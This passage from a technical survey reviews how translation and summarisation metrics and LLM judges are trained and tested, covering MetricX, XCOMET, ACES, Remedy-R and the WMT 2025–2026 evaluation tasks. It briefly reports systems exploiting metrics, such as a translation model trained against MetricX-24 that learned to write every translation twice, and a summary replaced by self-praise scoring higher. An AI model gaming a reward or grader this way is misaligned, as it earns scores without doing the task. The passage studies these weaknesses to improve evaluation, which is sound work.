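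The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations are worse, because MBR decoding may choose good translations that are worded differently from the reference. But Pombal and colleagues also compared COMET with human ratings and found that COMET overrated the output of a system that used it for decoding.

The usual precaution is to evaluate with a metric that was not used in the optimisation. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), for example, used one version of COMETKiwi only to choose translations, then evaluated them with five other metrics and, for English into Japanese, with human raters. This is safer than using the same metric twice, but learned metrics can share biases because they have similar training data and encoders. Pombal and colleagues found that choosing translations with BLEURT also inflated their COMET scores. Kovacs, Deutsch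 and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had likewise found that learned metrics overrate translations chosen with a learned metric, even a different one.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict the affected metric's score from the scores of many other metrics, using translations from systems not optimised for that metric. For an optimised system, the predicted score replaces the actual one. On the 2024 WMT data, MintAdjust ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. However, if the other metrics overrate the same translations, the prediction will still be too high.

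The WMT organisers rely on human evaluation for the final ranking. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that used reranking or MBR decoding, and said that human evaluation would replace it.

### When the search improves translations

Optimising against a metric can improve translations even when it also inflates their scores. Pombal and colleagues cite several human evaluations in which people preferred translations chosen with a quality metric to those from ordinary decoding. Kovacs and colleagues found that people rated MBR translations even higher when several metrics were used together to choose them. These results are compatible with the number errors that Amrhein and Sennrich found, because a method can improve most sentences and still introduce more wrong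 numbers.

The benefit of reranking depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested reranking on translations from the 2025 WMT competition, which included output from GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. They drew eight translations at random for each of about 200 passages translated into Chinese and 200 into Russian, then compared the metrics' rankings with human ratings. The best learned metric had a Kendall correlation of 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian, where 0 means no relationship. The metrics picked the best of the eight translations in 11% to 18% of cases, compared with 12.5% for random choice.

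Prompted language models that compared two translations at a time did better, with correlations of up to 0.23 and 0.31, so the translations differed in ways that an automatic method could partly detect. Wu and colleagues used such a model instead of a learned metric to choose the translations they submitted in 2026.

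## Training metrics on synthetic errors

Language checks and extra rewards work around a metric's weaknesses, but developers can also try to fix the metric itself. A metric may overrate a kind of bad translation because its training data contains hardly any examples of it. Developers can then generate such translations automatically and train the metric to give them low scores, as Amrhein and Sennrich did for wrong numbers and names. Google's MetricX-24 applied this idea to a wider range of errors, and its developers published results with and without the synthetic examples.

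### Seven kinds of artificial translation

In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter version of mT5 to predict penalty points, from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for a useless one. To make the artificial examples, they sampled 500 translations from each of 49 language pairs in the WMT data of 2015 to 2022 and altered them. For punctuation, they instead made 250 examples for each of 11 punctuation marks. The last column of the table gives the penalty that the metric should learn to predict.

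| Type | Artificial candidate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | An empty string | 25 |
| Gibberish | Random words from references in the target language | 25 |
| Unrelated | A reference for some other source, of similar length | 25 |
| Undertranslation | The translation without one of its sentences, or without the last 20–80% of its words | 5–25 |
| Duplication | The translation twice in a row | 25 |
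| Missing punctuation | The reference without its final punctuation mark | 1 |
| Reference match | The reference itself | 0 |

The first six types are errors that MetricX often missed. The last type trains the metric to give a perfect score to a candidate identical to the reference, which it does not do reliably when trained only on human ratings.

The list of synthetic errors does not include copied source text or wrong-language output. The gibberish and unrelated sentences on it have the wrong content, but they are always in the target language.

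The first training stage used DA ratings, and the second mixed one DA rating with every four MQM ratings. Juraska and colleagues added one artificial example of each type per 100 ordinary examples in the first stage and one per 5,000 in the second. Given the length of the training runs, the model processed roughly 40,000 examples of each type in the first stage, counting repeats, and about 400 in the second. The final training left out the duplication examples because the model recognised duplicates without them.

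The training examples also come in three formats: source and candidate, candidate and reference, or all three texts, so one model can work with or without a reference. Juraska and colleagues hoped this hybrid model would also learn to rely less on a poor reference. They tested this on Chinese–English data with references known to be of low quality. The hybrid model agreed with human rankings 0.5 percentage points more often than a model trained only with references. With better references, the difference was 0.04 points. This is weak evidence that the hybrid model relies less on poor references, because it also gained 0.4 points for English–German and 0.9 for English–Chinese.

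### Accuracy with and without the artificial examples

To test the metric, Juraska and colleagues made new examples of all seven types from 2023 data and paired each with the original translation or the reference. The table gives the percentage of pairs that two versions of the hybrid model ranked correctly. The versions differ only in whether their training included synthetic examples.

| Type | With reference, before | With reference, after | Without reference, before | Without reference, after |
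|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 53.6 | 97.3 | 66.1 | 93.7 |
| Gibberish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Unrelated | 92.1 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| Undertranslation | 82.3 | 96.3 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| Duplication | 99.6 | 99.4 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| Missing punctuation | 85.6 | 82.4 | 73.9 | 69.3 |
| Reference match | 72.9 | 75.1 | 62.6 | 64.1 |

The largest gain was for empty translations. Before training on synthetic errors, the metric, when given a reference, scored an empty string below a real translation only about half the time. Reference matches improved little, but the goal isn't 100%, since a system's translation is sometimes better than the reference.

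Accuracy on missing punctuation fell slightly, from 85.6% to 82.4%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 153 pairs, so the drop would be five pairs. Juraska and colleagues suspect that the examples were misleading. Each example is a reference with one punctuation mark removed, but some references contain other errors that deserve a penalty larger than 1.

Ordinary human ratings can have a similar effect to synthetic examples. Adding DA ratings to a second training stage that had used only MQM ratings raised accuracy on undertranslation from 68.8% to 82.3%, and on duplication from 87.6% to 99.6%. The DA ratings go back to 2015 and cover more languages, so they probably include more output from weak systems.

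Training on synthetic examples did not clearly reduce the metric's agreement with human ratings. When the metric was given a reference translation, agreement on single translations rose by 0.1 to 0.4 points on three test sets and fell by 0.6 on a fourth. Agreement on the ranking of systems stayed the same on two of the test sets and rose by 1.3 and 1.7 points on the other two. Juraska and colleagues trained each version only once, so these differences could be due to chance.

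### XCOMET and SMAUG

Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) trained xCOMET to locate errors as well as score translations. It labels each piece of a word as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. It then computes an MQM score from these labels, which makes up two ninths of the final score.

Because critical errors are rare in MQM data, Guerreiro and colleagues added artificial hallucinations of three kinds. They replaced some translations with a random sentence and others with an unrelated sentence whose embedding was similar to the source's. In a third group, they repeated a phrase of two to four words up to ten times. They also trained on DEMETR, which Karpinska and colleagues had built as a test set.

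Guerreiro and colleagues then tested XCOMET with SMAUG, a program that generates translations with critical errors. Alves, Rei and colleagues had introduced SMAUG in *Robust MT Evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation* (2022) and used it to build a test set for metrics. Guerreiro and colleagues applied it to English translations in which XCOMET had detected no errors. The table shows how often the larger model, XCOMET-XXL, still detected none after SMAUG had added them.

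| Damage | Chinese–English | Hebrew–English |
|---|---|---|
| Number changed | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Negation error | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Name changed | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| Text added | 10.7% | 7.4% |
| Words masked and filled in again | 17.0% | 3.9% |

In Chinese–English translation, wrong names, wrong numbers and negation errors typically lowered the score by about 20 points out of 100. Earlier COMET models had barely penalized wrong names and numbers. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from training data with more bad translations, including DEMETR and the artificial hallucinations.

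DEMETR already contains wrong names, wrong numbers and reversed meanings, so the SMAUG results on these errors show that XCOMET can recognise familiar types of error in new sentences. They provide little evidence about unfamiliar types.

### Errors missing from the training data

A metric may learn to reject only the kinds of error in its training data. *Remedy-R* partly tests this hypothesis by scoring several kinds of bad output with MetricX-24 and XCOMET. Most of the items come from MSLC24, but the unrelated sentences come from FLORES-200. MetricX-24's scores are penalties, so −25 is the worst, while XCOMET's scores run from 0 to 100.

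| Candidate | Type in MetricX-24's artificial data? | MetricX-24, with reference | MetricX-24, without reference | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | Yes | −24.15 | −24.25 | 20 |
| Empty | Yes | −9.59 | −7.34 | 74 |
| Copied source | No | −12.59 | −11.36 | 82 |
| Wrong language | No | −3.06 | −2.51 | 86 |
| Text for an empty source and reference | No | −5.85 | −5.85 | 64 |

The scores for unrelated sentences and wrong-language output fit the hypothesis. MetricX-24 gives nearly the full penalty to unrelated sentences, which were part of its training, but penalizes a translation into the wrong language about as much as three minor errors. XCOMET was also trained on unrelated sentences, and it scores them far lower than anything else in the table.

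Empty candidates are an exception. MetricX-24 was trained to give them a penalty of 25, but it gives them less than 10, about the same as two major errors. This is consistent with its 97% accuracy in the earlier test, which only required it to rate an empty string worse than a real translation. The MSLC24 items also include single words and punctuation marks, while the training examples came from ordinary WMT segments.

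Training on a type of error did not guarantee that XCOMET would detect it well either. Guerreiro and colleagues tested how well metrics separate hallucinations from other translations, including ones with serious errors, in a set of about 3,400 German–English translations. Both XCOMET models had trained on artificial repetition. For hallucinations with repeated phrases, the smaller model had an AUC of 0.922, but the larger one had only 0.844, below the 0.883 of COMET-22's DA version.

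The hypothesis also fails in the other direction, because MetricX-24 penalizes copied source text more than empty output. It may have learned this from copies in the DA ratings. Duplication gives clearer evidence that training on some errors can help with others. Juraska and colleagues added synthetic examples to training data that had consisted only of MQM ratings. The added examples contained no duplicates, but accuracy on duplicates when scoring without a reference rose from 63.0% to 84.4%.

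Even so, Liu and colleagues found that a system trained to maximise MetricX-24 learned to write every translation twice. The duplicates in the accuracy test always had a space between the two copies. The trained system may have joined them differently, or its translations may have differed from the test's in other ways. A metric that accurately detects one version of an error may therefore still give high scores to another version.

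A more systematic experiment would leave out one type of error at a time, train on the rest and test on the missing one. It would also show which types of error help a metric learn to detect which others.

### Whether reliance on shared wording remains

Training on synthetic examples can raise a metric's test scores without making it less dependent on wording shared with the reference. The tests above can hardly detect this dependence. MetricX-24's developers made their test examples the same way as their training examples. SMAUG, like most of DEMETR, adds errors to a sentence but keeps most of its words, so a metric that rewards overlap can still pass.

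Two of MetricX-24's seven types of synthetic example could even strengthen the metric's dependence on overlap with the reference. Candidates that match the reference and candidates that lack only its final punctuation are the closest to it of all the synthetic candidates, and their penalties are only 0 and 1. The wrong translations in the hardest ACES name test are also near-copies of the reference, so a metric would need to train on near-copies with large penalties to learn to reject them.

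XCOMET still seems to depend somewhat on the reference. In the hallucination test, the larger model did slightly better without the reference (AUC 0.902) than with it (0.890). Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that the model relies too much on the reference when it has one, since a hallucination may share some words with the reference.

The results on ACES are more encouraging. An ensemble of XCOMET models correctly ranked 81% of pairs in the group of mistranslations that includes the adversarial paraphrases. MetricX-23, whose only synthetic training examples were empty translations and reference matches, ranked 70% correctly. XCOMET was not trained on ACES, so the benefit of its training on small errors may have transferred to a new test. But the two metrics differ in many other ways. For example, XCOMET was also trained to locate errors.

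### Language names in MetricX-25

Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, kept a small share of the same artificial data but replaced mT5 with the newer language model Gemma 3. They also added the names of the source and target languages to the input, with the country where the data gave one. They did this partly to keep the metric from penalising source text that may stay untranslated, or from treating a translation between two dialects as a copy.

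Language names in the input also make it easier to train a reference-free metric on wrong-language output, because the metric otherwise has no information about which language was requested. However, MetricX-25's developers did not add synthetic examples in which the translation is in the wrong language.

Knowles and colleagues tested the result in 2025 on 18 segments to be translated from Japanese into Chinese. Each had two candidate translations, one entirely in English and one that mixed English with Chinese. MetricX-25 scored the English one higher in 16 cases, even though the metric was given a Chinese reference. All the other reference-based metrics scored the mixed text higher every time. The set is small, and it is debatable how high a mixed text should score, but a Chinese reader can use at least part of it. One would expect this outcome if training did little to make the metric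 use the language name.

Suitable training examples would be easy to make. Some WMT test sets contain the same text in several languages, so developers could use a reference in the wrong language as the translation and label it with the maximum penalty. Copied sources are even easier to produce, though titles and names that should stay untranslated would need different labels.

MetricX-25 agreed with human ratings of single translations more often than MetricX-24 did, by 2.3 points for English–German and 3.8 for Japanese–Chinese. But it also gave empty candidates, which are rare, scores in the middle of its range.

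### Artificial errors for choosing a prompt

Some recent systems use a prompted LLM instead of training a metric. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, uses an LLM judge with a scoring rubric as its main metric. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 WMT evaluation task that uses a prompt for GPT-5.4. Garland and Berger chose the prompt and model by testing different options on earlier human ratings.

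They still needed artificial errors for Northern Sámi, which has very little data. They took 2,000 segments, left half unchanged and damaged the rest with punctuation errors, missing words, random extra words and pieces of source text. Neither author speaks the language, and they describe the result as "nowhere near equivalent to a real development dataset". Artificial errors used to choose a prompt can't teach the judge to recognise only those errors, but they can still favour a prompt that works better on random damage than on the fluent mistakes of a real system.

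## Large language models as judges

MetricX-24 and XCOMET usually needed training examples of an error before they penalized it heavily. An LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade text, might not need them, because it has already been trained on text in many languages and a developer can describe in the prompt what counts as an error. Later tests suggest that some LLM judges easily detect a sentence left in German, or Catalan output when Spanish was requested, but that others do not. Early tests on ACES had not shown this ability.

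### Three language models on ACES

Moghe and colleagues tested LLMs from three families on ACES. They submitted their article in February 2024, so the models date from 2023 or earlier. One judge was GEMBA-DA, a prompt for an OpenAI model that they call GPT Davinci-003 in one place and GPT-4 in another. The other two were the open models LLaMA-2 (7 billion parameters), trained mostly on English text, and Flan-Alpaca-XL (3 billion), whose base model was trained on multilingual data.

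Moghe and colleagues instructed the models to score each translation with a whole number from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"), then gave them the source, the reference and the translation. In a second version of the prompt, they left out the reference. They took the first number in each output as the score, or 0 if there was none. They also asked the models which of two translations was better, but the models tended to name one and then copy out both, so it was unclear whether the choice was a real judgement.

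The table gives the tau-like scores for six of the ten ACES categories and the total ACES-Score, with chrF for comparison.

| Category | chrF | GEMBA-DA, with reference | GEMBA-DA, without | LLaMA-2, with reference | LLaMA-2, without | Flan-Alpaca, with reference | Flan-Alpaca, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.162 | −0.031 | −0.322 | −0.580 | −0.552 | −0.656 | −0.832 |
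| Overtranslation | −0.696 | 0.472 | −0.034 | −0.564 | −0.524 | 0.026 | −0.744 |
| Real-world knowledge | −0.294 | 0.366 | 0.157 | −0.580 | −0.600 | −0.280 | −0.739 |
| Untranslated | 0.781 | −0.334 | −0.606 | −0.650 | −0.626 | −0.529 | −0.631 |
| Wrong language | 0.691 | 0.026 | −0.688 | −0.550 | −0.483 | −0.632 | −0.705 |
| Do not translate | 0.960 | −0.100 | −0.840 | −0.640 | −0.520 | −0.180 | −0.500 |
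| ACES-Score | 3.7 | −0.02 | −12.0 | −16.9 | −16.1 | −13.2 | −23.1 |

With a reference, GEMBA-DA scored well below chrF but above BLEU, which had −2.7. Without one, it had a positive score for real-world knowledge. Moghe and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their findings when they conclude that the LLMs did worse than string metrics, and that without a reference all of them had negative scores in every category. But these exceptions do not make any of the three LLMs a usable judge of single translations.

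The two open models also scored far below the baseline that assigned random scores, which had −3.6. The likely reason is ties, which count as errors. Suppose a judge gives both translations the same score in a share $t$ of pairs and picks the better one in a share $w$ of the rest. Its tau is then

$$\tau = 2(1 - t)\,w - 1$$

If the judge guesses whenever it does not tie, $w$ is 1/2 and $\tau = -t$. LLaMA-2's scores lie between −0.48 and −0.65 in every category, with or without a reference. A judge that ties in about half to two thirds of pairs and guesses in the rest would be expected to score in this range. LLaMA-2 therefore probably scored badly because it could not do the task at all, not because it preferred copied or wrong-language text.

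GEMBA-DA is different because its scores vary a lot between categories. With a reference, it did much better than chrF on overtranslation and real-world knowledge, where the correct choice depends on what words mean, and much worse on untranslated text, where matching characters is enough. It also produced many ties, which the published figures do not separate from wrong choices, so it is unclear how often GEMBA-DA gave an untranslated text the higher score.

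### Asking for errors instead of a score

GEMBA-MQM, a reference-free metric entered in the 2023 WMT competition, prompts GPT-4 to list the errors in a translation with their type and severity. A formula then turns the list into a score, as in human MQM annotation. Its ACES-Score was 6.4, better than chrF's but far below the 18.0 of that year's best metric.

GEMBA-MQM looks much better when measured by sensitivity, the average score gap within a pair. It had the largest gap in seven of the ten categories among the 2023 metrics with published figures. On untranslated text, it ranked only 55% of pairs correctly, fewer than MetricX-23-QE, but its sensitivity was 2.38, compared with 0.10 for MetricX-23-QE. GPT-4 probably found no error in either translation in many pairs, which produced ties, and deducted many points when it did find one.

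The sensitivity calculation may exaggerate this strength because it divides by the spread of a metric's scores on WMT data. If a judge gives most ordinary translations a perfect or nearly perfect score, that spread is small, which makes every gap look larger.

GEMBA-MQM also gained the most from information in the source. In the ACES test about the cooler air in the house, only one version of the source gives the reason. Adding the reason raised GEMBA-MQM's tau by 1.107, or 55 percentage points in pairs ranked correctly. The next largest gain was COMETKiwi's 0.454, or 23 points. Ties probably account for part of the difference. Without the reason, GPT-4 may have found no error in either candidate and tied them, which counts as wrong, while a metric with finely graded scores would rank half of such pairs correctly by chance. But to gain 55 points, GEMBA-MQM must have ranked at least 55% of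 the pairs correctly when the source gave the reason, so it must often have compared the translation with the source.

### Marking errors in SPAN-ACES

A judge that lists errors can give the right score for the wrong reason. To test for this, Moghe and colleagues created SPAN-ACES, a version of ACES that marks the planted error in every incorrect translation. A program marked most of these errors by comparing the incorrect translation with the correct one or the reference. Translators and linguists marked the errors where this method did not work, such as those in the adversarial paraphrases.

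The researchers tested GEMBA-MQM, XCOMET-XL and error detectors they made from the word vectors of COMET-22 and UniTE. The F1 score combines the share of marked passages that are correct with the share of planted errors found. A marked passage counts as correct only if it matches a planted error exactly. The other columns show each method's ACES-Score when it chooses the translation with fewer errors, or the one with the lower severity-weighted error total.

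| Method | F1 for marked errors (%) | ACES-Score, number of errors | ACES-Score, weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 word vectors | 26.9 | −4.3 | – |
| UniTE word vectors | 22.7 | −1.8 | – |
| XCOMET-XL | 10.6 | −5.3 | 1.1 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 8.7 | 1.8 | 8.8 |

The best result, 26.9, came from a metric that was not designed to mark errors. GPT-4 came last, although it was the best at choosing between translations. A judge can recognise the worse translation without marking exactly the right words, and the scoring is strict. For example, a copied or wrong-language sentence counts as a single error, so a judge that marks each foreign word separately gets no credit. Marking a genuine error other than the planted one also counts as a false alarm.

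People agree much more on these markings. When four of the researchers marked 100 examples, all four chose exactly the same passage in 82% of cases. But they had an advantage over the metrics because they knew which type of error to look for.

GEMBA-MQM's weighted ACES-Score of 8.8 was also higher than the 6.4 from the competition. Moghe and colleagues suggest that either the weights differed or OpenAI had changed the model behind GPT-4. If the model had changed, the same prompt would no longer define the same metric, and scores from different months would not be comparable. A downloaded metric does not have this problem as long as users keep the same version.

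### A judge trained to reason before scoring

*Remedy-R* (2025) trains open models to judge translations instead of relying on a prompt alone. The judge first writes an analysis of a translation's accuracy, fluency and completeness, then gives a score from 0 to 100. The models are versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on about 60,000 pairs of translations with MQM ratings from the 2020 WMT competition, all from English into German or Chinese into English.

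No one wrote model analyses for the judge to imitate. In each training step it analyses and scores two translations of a source, and a program checks whether their order agrees with the human ratings. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta \psi & \text{if the order is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong or the scores are tied} \end{cases}$$

The penalty $\psi$ encourages the judge to match the size of the human scores as well as their order, and $\beta$ sets its strength. If $e$ is the difference between the judge's score and the human score for one translation, that translation contributes

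$$\begin{cases} e^2 / 50 & \text{if } |e| \le 5 \\ |e|/5 - 1/2 & \text{if } |e| > 5 \end{cases}$$

and $\psi$ is the average over the two translations. Suppose the human scores are 90 and 70 and the judge gives 88 and 73. The contributions are 0.08 and 0.18, so $\psi$ is 0.13 and the reward is $1 - 0.13\beta$. Small differences cost little because human ratings are themselves imprecise. For the 7B model, adding this penalty raised accuracy on single translations from 52.7% to 54.8%.

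The reward discourages ties, which had hurt the earlier judges. Even so, on data from the 2022 competition, the trained 32B judge scored 55.2% on single translations, behind a large MetricX model at 58.8%. It was better at comparing systems, ranking 91.6% of system pairs correctly, compared with 85.0% for MetricX.

Averaging several runs of the judge helped mainly with single translations. On the 2023 data, averaging six runs raised the 7B model's accuracy on single translations from 49.9% to 53.6% and left its accuracy on systems unchanged at 93.7%. The gain may be partly because averages take many more values than single scores, and the accuracy measure favours metrics with finely graded scores.

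### Empty, copied and wrong-language text

Unlike MetricX-24 and XCOMET, Remedy-R was trained without artificial errors. Its developers tested it on the stress test, based mainly on MSLC24, in which those two metrics had scored several kinds of bad output too high. The table shows average scores out of 100. GEMBA-ESA prompts GPT-4 to identify a translation's errors and then score it.

| Judge or metric | Reference | Empty | Copied source | Wrong language | Mixed languages | Unrelated |
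|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | Yes | 57.0 | 69.9 | 67.8 | 65.6 | 45.2 |
| XCOMET | Yes | 73.8 | 82.0 | 85.7 | 71.8 | 20.3 |
| GEMBA-ESA | No | 14.0 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 18.1 | 1.3 |
| Remedy-R 7B | Yes | 1.0 | 76.9 | 43.7 | 60.6 | 1.5 |
| Remedy-R 7B | No | 0.8 | 90.4 | 33.2 | 65.4 | 2.0 |
| Remedy-R 14B | Yes | 0.0 | 11.4 | 14.6 | 37.6 | 0.6 |
| Remedy-R 14B | No | 0.0 | 28.1 | 12.1 | 35.5 | 1.0 |
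| Remedy-R 32B | Yes | 0.0 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 46.0 | 1.3 |
| Remedy-R 32B | No | 0.0 | 1.3 | 8.0 | 43.8 | 3.5 |

The 32B model's scores are close to ideal. It gives scores near zero to empty, copied, wrong-language and unrelated text, and a middling score to mixed text that keeps its meaning. The middling score shows that the judge does not simply give low scores to anything unusual.

*Remedy-R* describes the whole model family as sharply penalizing copied source text, but only the two larger models do. The 7B model scored copies at 76.9 with a reference and 90.4 without one, worse than XCOMET. A copy omits nothing and adds nothing, so it may do well on accuracy and completeness, two of the judge's three criteria, unless the judge first detects that the text is untranslated.

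All three models had the same training data, prompt and reward, so the training method alone cannot explain why the larger ones reject copies. GEMBA-ESA, which had no special training, also scored copies low. The ability may come mostly from the underlying language model. Scoring the same items with the Qwen2.5 models before this training would test that, but the comparison does not include them.

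The developers tested their own metric and published averages, which can hide erratic behaviour. In the original MSLC24 study, GEMBA-ESA usually gave empty text the lowest possible score but occasionally gave it the highest. Its average of 14.0 would fit a judge that gives empty text 0 six times out of seven and 100 the seventh time. If such a judge is used to choose the best of many outputs, an occasional 100 could lead it to choose an empty one.

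The test also covers only errors that affect the whole output or large parts of it. It has no adversarial paraphrases and no near-copies of the reference with one wrong name, so it cannot show whether a judge that reasons first depends less on shared wording.

Reading the judge's analysis might help users spot such mistakes if the analysis is sound. The developers asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how well the source and translation supported the analyses. The average rating was between 76.9 and 79.5 out of 100, depending on the size of the judge. But an analysis can be accurate without being the reason for the score, and GPT-4o-mini is itself an LLM judge.

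### How judges use the source and the reference

LLM judges can rely on the reference as heavily as learned metrics do. Gain and colleagues summarise experiments by Huang and colleagues (2024), who gave judges the translation alone, with the source, with the reference, or with both. GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked systems with an accuracy of 0.891 when given the reference, which fell to 0.876 when the source was added. Its agreement with human ratings of single translations also fell. Several open models behaved similarly, even after training for the task.

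Huang and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which measure an input's contribution by averaging the effect of adding it to each combination of the other inputs. The reference generally contributed much more than the source. In a separate test with obvious translation errors, even strong models sometimes failed to use information in the source.

Gain and colleagues object to withholding the source from the judge because this would adapt the evaluation to the judge's weakness. A judge without the source can agree well with human ratings on average, but it cannot detect an error in the reference or decide between two readings of an ambiguous one. They suggest asking the judge to compare the translation with the source before showing it the reference, though they have not tested this. They also did not run their replacement test, which swaps the source or the reference for an unrelated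 one, on any LLM judge.

If a judge is able to use the source, leaving out the reference forces it to. GEMBA-DA's ACES-Score fell from −0.02 to −12.0 without a reference, whereas GEMBA-MQM, which never uses a reference, gained more from the source than any other metric in the test about the house. The stress test of Remedy-R suggests that larger models need the reference less. Removing it raised the 14B model's score for copies from 11.4 to 28.1 but made almost no difference to the 32B model. Stronger models may therefore depend on the reference less than Huang and colleagues' figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo suggest.

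### The WMT tasks of 2025 and 2026

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent comparison of judges and metrics, covering 48 automatic evaluators and 16 language pairs, including English into Bhojpuri and Maasai. The task's organisers chose source texts that were hard to translate and longer than in previous years. They also wanted to know whether evaluators could handle problems typical of LLM translation, such as wordy output and output in the wrong language.

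LLM judges did best at deciding which of two systems was better. On single segments, however, the older metrics YiSi-1 (which compares word vectors), chrF and BERTScore filled the top three groups in the ranking, ahead of both the LLM judges and the learned metrics that had led in recent years. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis.

Access to a reference may explain part of this. All three of these metrics use one, while several of the LLM judges do not, including GEMBA-v2, which runs on GPT-4.1 mini, and TASER-No-Ref, which runs on OpenAI's o3. The choice of segments may also have contributed. Human annotators rated only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most between systems, as measured by chrF. Closeness to the reference may be more informative when translations differ this much in wording.

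Despite this result, chrF may still have the weaknesses it showed on ACES, because ordinary translations contain few of the cases that ACES tests. The challenge sets research teams submitted in 2025 again exposed serious problems across current evaluators. Some gave high scores to fluent but irrelevant text, some showed gender bias, and scores were unstable for poor or unusual output. Evaluators also agreed poorly with human judgments for languages with little data.

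Marking errors also remained difficult, although the scoring was more lenient than in SPAN-ACES. It counted matching characters instead of whole passages and gave half credit for an error marked with the wrong severity. The evaluators were far behind human annotators, and their results varied widely between languages.

WMT (2026) extended the task to 21 language pairs and added a test in which evaluators must decide whether a segment is free of errors. This addresses a limit of contrastive pairs, which a judge can pass by scoring one translation slightly above the other, without deciding whether either is good enough to publish. The challenge sets continued, with some teams building difficult examples and others scoring them. The task's page describes these tests but does not give results.

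For the 2026 references, the organisers also adopted a new approach. They corrected machine translations or generated and selected translations automatically, instead of commissioning them from scratch. A corrected machine translation is likely to keep much of the wording of the system that produced it. If that system or a similar one is being evaluated, a metric that rewards overlap with the reference may favour it. Judges that work from the source may therefore have an advantage.

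Results for GPT-4, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. In a more recent reranking test by Wu and colleagues (2026), prompted models did better than learned metrics. But the test used ordinary competition output, so it does not show how these models judge copied or wrong-language text.

### Naming the target language in the prompt

Unlike a reference-free metric such as COMETKiwi, an LLM judge can take the requested language into account if the prompt names it. The prompt that Moghe and colleagues published for GEMBA-DA doesn't name the language. GEMBA-DA ranked 51% of the wrong-language pairs correctly when it had a reference, which shows the language indirectly, but only 16% without one.

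Of the ten categories, tau fell most without the reference for wrong-language output (by 0.71) and for titles that should stay untranslated (by 0.74). In both, the reference contains information that the source does not, namely which language the user wants or which words to keep. Naming the language could replace the first kind of information but not the second. It is also unlikely to have prevented the fall of 0.56 for additions, where the error does not involve the choice of language.

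A judge that knows the requested language must also recognise which language the translation is in, which is hard for closely related languages and short sentences. It must then deduct enough points for a mismatch, the amount $\lambda$ in the earlier model of the Catalan test. The judge has no basis for this deduction unless it knows the requested language, and even then $\lambda$ can be too small.

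Remedy-R's training prompt names both languages and tells the judge to penalize untranslated text. All three model sizes were trained with this prompt, but with a reference, the 7B model gave wrong-language text 43.7 points, the 14B model 14.6 and the 32B model 8.3. The 7B model still gave copied text 76.9 points despite the same instruction. MetricX-25 also receives the names of the languages, yet it usually scored English text higher than text partly in the requested Chinese.

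A researcher could measure $\lambda$ directly by giving a judge the same English source and Catalan translation twice, naming Catalan as the target language in one prompt and Spanish in the other. Only the target language would change, so the difference between the two scores would be the penalty for the wrong language. Repeating this with pairs of distant and closely related languages would also show whether the judge can tell the languages in each pair apart.

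Telling the judge the target language does not help it catch errors in translations that are in that language. A translation that swaps Oslo and Zurich, or replaces Madonna with Garza, is still in English, as requested. To catch these errors, the judge has to compare the details of the translation with the source, and a reference with nearly the same words may still mislead it.

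## Summaries and open-ended answers

The graders discussed so far scored translations, where the source determines the content. Summaries and answers to open questions can vary more: two people summarising the same news article may pick different facts, and a request for advice can have many good answers and no source text. Two causes of failure are the same as in translation. Graders still give high scores to text that resembles the source or the reference, and they are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data. But some of the fixes for translation don't work here, because they rely on a single source and a narrow range of correct outputs.

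### Damaging human-written text

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested metrics on translation, summarisation and open-ended generation, in which a model continues a text. In each test, they damaged human-written texts in one way and compared the metric's average score before and after. A metric failed if the damaged texts scored at least as high as the originals, or if more damage of the same kind did not lower the score further. For summarisation, the originals were the published summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, and ten other human summaries of each article served as references.

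One test cut off the end of the text. BERTScore failed it on summaries, as did several other metrics, including ROUGE, the standard string metric for summaries. BERTScore's precision is the average similarity of the candidate's words to the reference, so deleting poorly matching words raises it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three equally long sentences have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Precision is 0.7, and deleting the last sentence raises it to 0.8. If recall falls from 0.7 to 0.62, $F_1$ stays at 0.70. He et al. suspect that this happens because summaries of the same article resemble each other more at the start than at the end.

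Every metric passed the same test on single translated sentences, where the two human translations differed by only a few words. The failures therefore seem to happen when the reference differs a lot from a good candidate, which is normal for summaries. He et al. suggest reporting precision and recall separately or giving recall more weight.

The table shows some of the other failures. Higher scores are better for every metric.

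| Change to the text | Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random tokens at the start | MAUVE with GPT-2 | 0.961 | 0.949 |
| Ten random tokens at the start | MAUVE with RoBERTa | 0.969 | 0.037 |
| Ten random tokens at the end | MAUVE with GPT-2 | 0.961 | 0.005 |
| Random string of the ten commonest four-word phrases | GPT-2 perplexity, sign reversed | −25.6 | −4.5 |
| Last four words repeated 30 times | BARTScore | −2.98 | −2.35 |
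| Summary replaced by a sentence praising it | UniEval | 0.864 | 0.905 |

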